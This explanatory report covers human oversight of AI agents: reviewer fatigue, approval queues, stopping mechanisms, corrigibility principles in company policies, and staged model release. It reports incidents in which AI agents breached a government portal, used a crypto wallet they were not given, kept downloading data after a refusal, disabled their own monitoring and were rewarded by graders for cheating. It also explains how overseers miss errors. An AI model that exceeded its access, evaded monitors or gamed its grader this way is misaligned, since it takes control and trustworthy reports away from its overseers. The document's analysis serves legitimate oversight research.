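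Such a large drop in so short a time calls for some caution. The researchers observed the centres rather than running an experiment, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the drop. The study also measured what doctors found on their own, not whether they could spot the AI's errors. But a doctor who misses more growths without help is presumably less likely to notice one that the software misses.

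Mitchell and colleagues argue that something similar happens to people who supervise AI agents: "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over more of a task, its user does less of the reasoning and loses track of the situation. The user then relies more on a fluent summary or a passed test when deciding whether to approve the work. If developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the next agent gets better at producing work that tired people approve. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval stops depending on whether the work is correct.

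Supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine because the agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way, whereas a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge. This difference has been offered as a reason to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but it doesn't show that they can't. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, let the agent run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often, which may be a sign that they are adapting.

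Mitchell and her colleagues agree with critics that better logs and explanations would help, but argue that these would not solve the problem, because users rarely study every detail and an explanation can itself persuade someone to accept a mistake. They also argue that training AI on the approvals of worn-out reviewers is a poor way to produce the well-aligned AI that some people expect to make oversight unnecessary.

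The weakest part of their case is the evidence that the damage lasts. They cite people's own reports of fading skills and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. A participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly said their coding skills were "getting rusty". None of this measures whether someone who supervises agents for a year becomes a worse supervisor, which is a reasonable suspicion that still needs testing.

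### When people and AI decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, despite the common hope that the two would catch each other's mistakes. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was.

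These experiments used systems several generations old, and today's AI outperforms people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, human review should now reduce accuracy more often than it did then. The newer experiments are consistent with that prediction but don't settle it. Anthropic's testers would have added almost nothing to the AI reviewer, while Yan's participants stopped many actions they would have regretted. An average over such different tasks is also a poor guide to any particular one.

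Ben Green, whose list of oversight policies came up earlier, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people can't perform the checks these policies assign to them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame its front-line staff for the results.

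Green proposed that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, then provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both arguments to public review. His first claim is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee algorithms effectively, because reviewers did much better in some experiments than in others. But that variation strengthens the case for his proposal, since nobody can tell from a written policy whether reviewers will catch 14 percent of mistakes or 60 percent.

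### A model of fatigue

Sending more actions to a person might seem safer, but each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this trade-off into a simple model. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of requests, C, and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number n is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

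After the first C requests, each further request lowers the reviewer's chance of catching a mistake by 2 percentage points, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity (C) of 25, for example, the reviewer catches every mistake up to request 25, has a 50 percent chance at request 50, and reaches the floor at request 65.

Suppose an agent sends this reviewer 100 requests, and every tenth one is dangerous. If a filter automatically clears half of the requests, including one dangerous one, the reviewer sees the other 50. Nine of those are dangerous, or about one in five.

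| Dangerous action | Place in the full queue | Chance of a catch | Place in the filtered queue | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 30 | 90% | 15 | 100% |
| 4 | 40 | 70% | 20 | 100% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 100% |
| 6 | 60 | 30% | 30 | 90% |
| 7 | 70 | 20% | 35 | 80% |
| 8 | 80 | 20% | 40 | 70% |
| 9 | 90 | 20% | 45 | 60% |
| 10 | 100 | 20% | Never reaches the reviewer | 0% |
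| Expected catches | | 5.2 of 10 | | 8.0 of 10 |

With the full queue, the reviewer misses 4.8 dangerous actions on average. With the filter, the total missed falls to 2, because the filter misses one and the reviewer misses one of the other nine, so the reviewer stops more dangerous actions despite seeing fewer.

This depends on a reasonably good filter. If the filter let four dangerous actions through and the other six came at every eighth request, 4.9 would be missed in total, slightly more than with no filter. This also depends on the reviewer's capacity. Someone who could review 100 requests without tiring would catch all ten dangerous actions, so the filter would only add a miss.

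Turan ran a fuller simulation with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be hard to classify. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64 percent of the actions and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, sending every action let 39 percent of the dangerous ones through, while the best setting sent 72 percent of the actions and let 22 percent of the dangerous ones through.

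No human took part in the simulation, and Turan says its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody fitted the numbers in the formula to real people. The formula's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer never errs. If reviewers instead behaved like Anthropic's testers, catching 17 percent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, the filter in the example above would reduce total misses only from 8.9 to about 8.5. Shortening the queue therefore helps good reviewers who are overworked much more than reviewers who weren't reading the requests to begin with.

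The filter also needs a rule for what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but a company setting up such a filter still has to decide whose standard to use.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists plan review as one alternative to approving every action. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of prompts, which suggests that they do engage with plans. These figures don't show whether users notice a dangerous step in a plan. To find out, Anthropic would have to repeat its experiment with a bad step planted in a plan. Relying on a plan after reviewing it is also risky, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues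 cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

Microsoft, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Turan's model supports the idea, but Yan's experiment shows that fewer requests don't always make reviewers more careful. In a second group, an AI model cleared eight harmless actions and left ten for the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, slightly less than the people who reviewed all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the benefit might appear only in longer sessions.

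A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, postponing most of their decisions, and later approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Overall they blocked about 40 percent of it, the worst result of the three groups, although they reported feeling no less in control. Yan assigned some of these participants later and not at random, so the exact gap between the groups is uncertain. But people who want a firm limit should probably choose "never" while they are calm, because "ask" leaves them to decide again in the middle of a task.

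A reviewer may miss an error because the agent's log is long and hard to follow. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Although the time saved is useful, the added confidence is a drawback without better accuracy, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

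Mitchell and her colleagues recommend that reviewers sometimes write down their own view before seeing the machine's. This seems the most direct way to counter the influence that Herdağdelen and colleagues measured, since an analyst who had already chosen a method would at least notice if the machine changed their mind. It takes time, and it works only where a person can form a view without the machine. Mitchell and her colleagues also warn that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

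In Turan's model, switching to a fresh reviewer after every 25 requests would catch all ten dangerous actions. If fresh reviewers caught only 17 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did early on, the same rotation would catch fewer than two. Rotation only addresses fatigue, and it is hard to arrange for the many people who supervise an agent on their own computer. Mitchell and her colleagues also suggest that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving the work, which would rule out most of those people.

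*Practice without AI.* Skill in the underlying task seems to matter. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports the advice to have staff regularly do the work themselves. How much practice it takes to preserve a skill is unknown. It may be more than one would expect, since the Polish doctors' detection rate fell while they were still performing some examinations without AI.

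An employer can plant known errors in the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's experiment was the same kind of test, and it exposed a weakness that approval rates alone couldn't have shown. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that a bank's claim about how much control people have over an agent should fail if the logs show reflexive acceptance.

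Planted errors might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and across the whole study a visible failure made no difference to later detection. Participants also improved from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort.

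Mitchell and her colleagues caution that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. For example, a refund clerk who refused every claim would catch every planted fraud. To detect this, the shop would also have to plant honest claims and count how many the clerk refused.

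## Stopping or correcting a system that is already running

Reviewers let many bad actions through, so people also need to be able to stop a system after it has started. Besides a stop button, this requires someone to notice the problem, have the authority to act and reach the control in time. The system then has to halt in a safe state.

Any of these can go wrong at the shop. A night clerk might notice that the refund agent keeps paying the same new account, but only the finance director is allowed to freeze payments, and she is asleep. She might log in after the money has gone. Or she might freeze everything after the agent has marked forty claims as paid but before it sends the money. The shop's records would then show forty refunds that customers had not received.

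### Pausing, overriding, undoing and shutting down

"Stopping" can mean several interventions, which leave different problems behind.

| Intervention | What it does | At the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The system waits and can continue later | The agent holds its payments while a clerk checks one | A half-finished task may do harm while it waits |
| Override | A person's decision replaces one of the system's, and the system carries on | The clerk refuses a refund that the agent approved | The fault behind the bad decision remains |
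| Undo | A person reverses an effect | The bank returns a mistaken payment | Many effects are irreversible |
| Shut down | The system stops and won't restart by itself | The shop cuts the agent off from the payment service | Earlier effects remain, and someone has to take over the work |

People can override an automatic system only if it yields to their commands. In 1994, the pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 tried to continue a landing while the autopilot was in a mode for aborting one. In that mode, manual control did not override it. The conflicting commands made the plane stall, and 264 people died in the crash. Engineers later reprogrammed the autopilot so that it would always yield to the pilots.

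Pausing is the mildest option, and experienced users of coding agents do it regularly. Developers can also pause a model's training. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in 2026, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring it added to notice trouble sooner raised its computing needs by about a fifth, which is a substantial increase.

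A developer can shut down the copies of a model that it runs, but not copies that others have downloaded. This is one reason not to release a model for download.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the software that sent Knight Capital's orders to the stock exchanges nearly destroyed the firm. Knight was an American broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

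Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the function on. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old function when an order was complete. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling after they had been filled. It made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

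That is an average of roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions (shares it had sold without owning them) of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The account that held these positions had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in about a second, too quickly for anyone to have read the number on the screen.

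But reaction time explains only a small part of the loss. If someone had disconnected Knight from the market after one minute, the loss at the same even pace would have been around $10 million. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes because they lacked almost everything else required to stop the system. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 automatic emails pointing to the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

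Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which reactivated the old function on those servers too. Knight would have lost far less money if it had disconnected the system before diagnosing the fault, but that requires someone who knows they are allowed to stop a tenth of the market's trading when they only suspect a problem.

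Nor did stopping the orders undo anything. Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of positions that it had to get rid of.

### Limits that act before a person can

A person can't react within a second, so market regulators require automatic limits. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. People decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and software checks each order before it reaches the market. The software adds the order to the firm's existing positions and outstanding orders, and blocks it if the total is too high.

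Knight had several limits that sounded similar. One rejected orders priced more than 9.5 percent away from the best market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had. Some of Knight's trading strategies shut down automatically when their losses grew too large. Knight had also recorded the $2 million limit, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The rule also requires regular reviews of the controls and a certification by the chief executive, and Knight did not meet either requirement. It paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

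US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The halt gives people time to think during a general panic, but it does little for a firm like Knight, which can ruin itself even when the index barely moves.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a comparable safeguard for the company's own research, a central system announced in November 2026 that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job directly. Once Control Room has marked a job as stopped, the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request for output, but the job may run on for up to 35 seconds because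 that software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

Thirty-five seconds is quick for an agent writing a report. At Knight's average speed, it would have allowed about 52,000 more trades.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits research, where an interrupted experiment wastes time and money but rarely hurts anyone. It would be dangerous in software that is flying a plane. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. The company has separate procedures for taking down its public products.

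### Training models to accept correction

Every stop described so far acts on the system from outside. The second safeguard is to build a model that cooperates when people try to stop or change it, a property researchers call corrigibility. It matters most for capable agents, which may be able to get around external controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published documents describing this kind of cooperation.

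OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers the subject in the most detail. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human oversight. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) details the new version's separate principle on oversight. A model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or stop it. It must not hide relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The principle also covers human control over future models, so a model shouldn't help its successor escape correction. A model that disagrees with a decision should object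 through proper channels where they exist.

This principle is at the highest level of the Spec, where no instruction in a conversation can override it. The August version already said that models should not have avoiding shutdown as a goal, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight. OpenAI also added that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test. If models behave the same way in tests and in use, testers can measure how safe they are. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the oversight section but found it odd that the addition mentions only side effects, since the direct effects may be just as real. He also regretted that OpenAI had moved another principle, on limiting side effects, from the highest level to one that users can override.

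The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on virtue with the Spec's rules of action. But the two documents prescribe much the same behaviour on oversight. For the current period of AI development, the constitution prioritises not undermining legitimate human oversight, even over Claude's broader ethical judgment. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to resist correction.

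Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, a refund agent that lacked permission to open an account would report that it couldn't finish, even if it had come across a colleague's password.

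Anthropic and OpenAI use their documents in training, though OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. When Microsoft published its draft code, it hadn't used it in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that it should guide the development of models from 2027, so it is too early to ask whether the code works. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents are evidence of what the companies are aiming for, not of what their models do.

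### When the overseer is wrong

The main argument for a model deferring to its overseers is that it may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Suppose they disagree 100 times about whether it should stop, and the model is right 90 times. Each time it correctly ignores them, it saves $1,000, and each time it wrongly ignores them, it loses $20,000. If it always ignored them, it would save $90,000 and lose $200,000. It would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time to break even. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes some time, while failing to stop can do much more harm.

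By the same calculation, a model that was right 99 times out of 100 would save 99,000 dollars and cost 20,000, which makes permanent deference hard to defend. If people could measure a model's judgment that well, including in rare and dangerous cases, deferring would become the worse choice. At present they can't, and a model with bad aims would have good reason to look reliable while people were measuring it.

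In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec also warns that a model which privately decides what people "really" want undermines their agency, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to warn someone who is about to send an angry email, and then to leave the choice to them. That is harder to accept when a stranger, rather than the sender, bears the consequences.

Suppose the finance director orders the refund agent to reject all valid claims until the end of the year so that the accounts look better. She is its legitimate overseer, and a model that obeyed her every order would cheat hundreds of customers. Human clerks might have refused or called a lawyer. Replacing them with a model that always obeys removes this check on the director, which existed without anyone having to design it.

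The solution is to distinguish refusing an order from resisting control. If the agent refuses to reject the claims, the director can still switch it off, replace it or do the work herself. If it secretly pays the claims or locks her out, she has lost control of it, and next time the agent may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution makes this distinction explicitly. OpenAI's Spec also absolutely prohibits some actions, such as helping with persecution or mass surveillance, so neither document requires an AI to obey every order.

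This doesn't settle the case where the bad instruction is itself a correction, for example if the director has the agent retrained until it no longer objects to cheating customers. OpenAI's principle protects the legitimate decisions of authorised people, so the agent would have to judge whether an order to commit fraud counts as legitimate. Even a very deferential model needs some judgment of its own, if only to recognise who may give it orders. Retraining of this kind is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

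While nobody can verify a model's judgment, it still seems better for the model to accept correction by default. But then other people, such as auditors, courts and colleagues, have to protect against a bad overseer, and they can act only if they find out what the overseer is doing.

### Months to notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in Information Age, the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach or hadn't reported it, the people running the portal had no reason to look for an intruder or repair the weakness for at least two months.

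Being able to stop a system within 35 seconds of deciding to is of little use if the decision comes two months late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The four it added that week all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later.

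In another June incident, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. OpenAI didn't tell Fortune which website this was, so it may or may not have been the Medicare portal. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, but it carried on. Microsoft's rule about failing the task was written for situations like this. But training can reward an agent for carrying on. The automated grader that scored the agent's work didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, and marked some of the resulting answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has argued that undetected cheating of this kind earns a reward in training and so becomes more likely.

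OpenAI has also disclosed that some agents weakened the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The delays are long partly because of when OpenAI started looking. It set up its disclosure page after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That attack became public in July, and a search that began in August could only find June incidents late. Since then, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation work, and has blocked models from the live internet during both. It disclosed an incident from 6 October within ten days, which is encouraging. But the list can't include October incidents that nobody has found yet, so recent delays will look short whether or not monitoring has improved.

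The list is also OpenAI's own selection. Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the disclosure framework is voluntary, so the company may withhold some incidents. Before the framework existed, researchers and journalists sometimes reported incidents first, for example when OpenAI's agents used a German wiki page as a message board. A developer that publishes 19 incidents may be no worse than one that publishes none. A rule that punished only disclosed failures would discourage companies from looking for them.

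## Restricting who can use a model

A developer that may take months to notice its model misbehaving has good reason to limit who can use it from the start. Restricted deployment means releasing a model only to some users, only for some uses, or in stages, or keeping it inside the company. This is a much blunter control than an approval step that stops a single payment, because withholding a model prevents all outside use, good or bad.

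### From internal use to downloadable weights

Developers usually widen access to a new model in steps. Their own staff use it first, then a few outside testers, then vetted customers, and then anyone with an account. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. A developer can skip a step or stop at any of them.

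| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can withdraw | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and the company's own agents | All use of the model | Effects of the model's work, such as code already in other systems |
| Outside testers | A few invited researchers | The testers' access | What the testers learned |
| Vetted customers | Organisations that the developer has approved | One customer's access, or one capability | Answers already given, such as a list of security holes |
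| General access | Anyone with an account | The same, or the whole model | Answers already given, now to millions of people |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Only its own download page | Every copy |

At every level up to general access, the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so the developer can refuse any request. If the shop's refund agent used such a model and the developer switched it off, the agent would stop working. If the shop had downloaded the weights, the agent could keep running, even without an internet connection. The developer could revoke the licence, but it wouldn't know who had the weights and couldn't delete them from those people's computers. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A thief who copies the weights can do all of this too, so a developer that wants to restrict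 a model also has to protect its weights from theft.

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives forced Anthropic to pull earlier versions of its two most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, from use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the company later restored access to one of them, Fable 5. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same directive could have closed the download page, but copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

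### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release famous in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed in. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

Two graduate students at Brown University published their own reconstruction of the full GPT-2 model in August, before OpenAI released the original. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or perhaps the nine-month delay gave researchers time to prepare. We can't tell which, because we can't observe what would have happened without the delay.

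OpenAI published weights at every stage, so it could have stopped at any point but couldn't have withdrawn what it had already published. It staged the public release by model size, smallest first, but shared larger versions early with selected partners in AI and security. Developers now stage access to their strongest models mostly by who the user is and what they ask about.

### One model under two names

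Anthropic released its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only a handful of organisations in early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The company considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports.

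The public version was Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June together with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model. When a Fable user asks about certain topics, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards. It went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic runs with the US government.

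The criteria for access have since widened. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. Each field has its own verification programme.

Vetting customers makes sense here because a question often doesn't reveal how the answer will be used. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might both ask a model to find security flaws in the hospital's software. Refusing everyone leaves the hospital exposed, and answering everyone helps the gang. But the arrangement depends on Fable's safeguards, because someone who found a reliable way around them would have much of what Mythos offers without applying for access.

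OpenAI divides access in a similar way. On 1 September 2026, it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It would still release Astra broadly but at first limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's scheme also covers biology, and Anthropic sells the less restricted version as a separate product. Both companies decide whom to trust, and an applicant they turn down has no obvious place to appeal.

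### From a test result to a restriction

Companies make these decisions under a safety framework, a published policy that sets safeguards according to a model's measured or expected capabilities. The company describes a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and adds the matching safeguards once a model has it or may soon have it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models above it, Anthropic plans to run automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, exempt trusted users from some of the filters, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and protect the model's weights from theft. The split between Fable and Mythos follows the same pattern, in which a finding about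 what the model can do leads to a filter for most people and an exemption for a few.

The policy was stricter in its original form, which committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model was far enough below the next threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

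Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace. That could well be true, but every developer can say the same about the others, and if they all do, the recommendations bind nobody. Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment if two conditions are met: it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second condition will be hard to meet while OpenAI also has unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones.

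### Anthropic's announcement of 10 November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the securities filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for automated research. A developer meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic doesn't think the first is close.

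Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as making at least two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If models normally become 9 times better in a year, counting both extra computing power and better methods, doubling that pace would make them 81 times better. Anthropic takes the normal pace to be either the one it would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has sustained without that help, whichever is faster. The definition also requires that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up and that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

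The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it observes or expects. In November it acted on an expected doubling, basing its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had seen in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how quickly the wording changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. That judgment is compatible with the next day's decision, which concerned where the company's research was heading.

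Acting on a forecast is sensible, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished. But a forecast gives outsiders little to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The consequences are mostly more monitoring and stronger security. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from staff or from the models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better in-house attempts to break its own safeguards. It will report on all of this, subject to review by an outside expert. None of these plans closes a model to any user or delays a release, and a customer would have noticed no change on 11 November. A finding about biological weapons, by contrast, changes what a customer can ask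 Fable.

### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research through about fifteen interviews and internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its staff wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

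The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was.

Much of the remaining evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so readers have a judgment from evaluators who saw the evidence, which is better than the company's word alone, but they can't examine the reasoning behind it.

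An episode from August shows why that matters. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one set of private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

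The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so nobody could have settled the question by measuring more carefully. Still, a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic privately believed. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk.

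Thresholds may also become harder to apply. The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capabilities of public models that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Internal use is deployment too

A company may still use a model internally when no customer has access to it. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In its October securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September.

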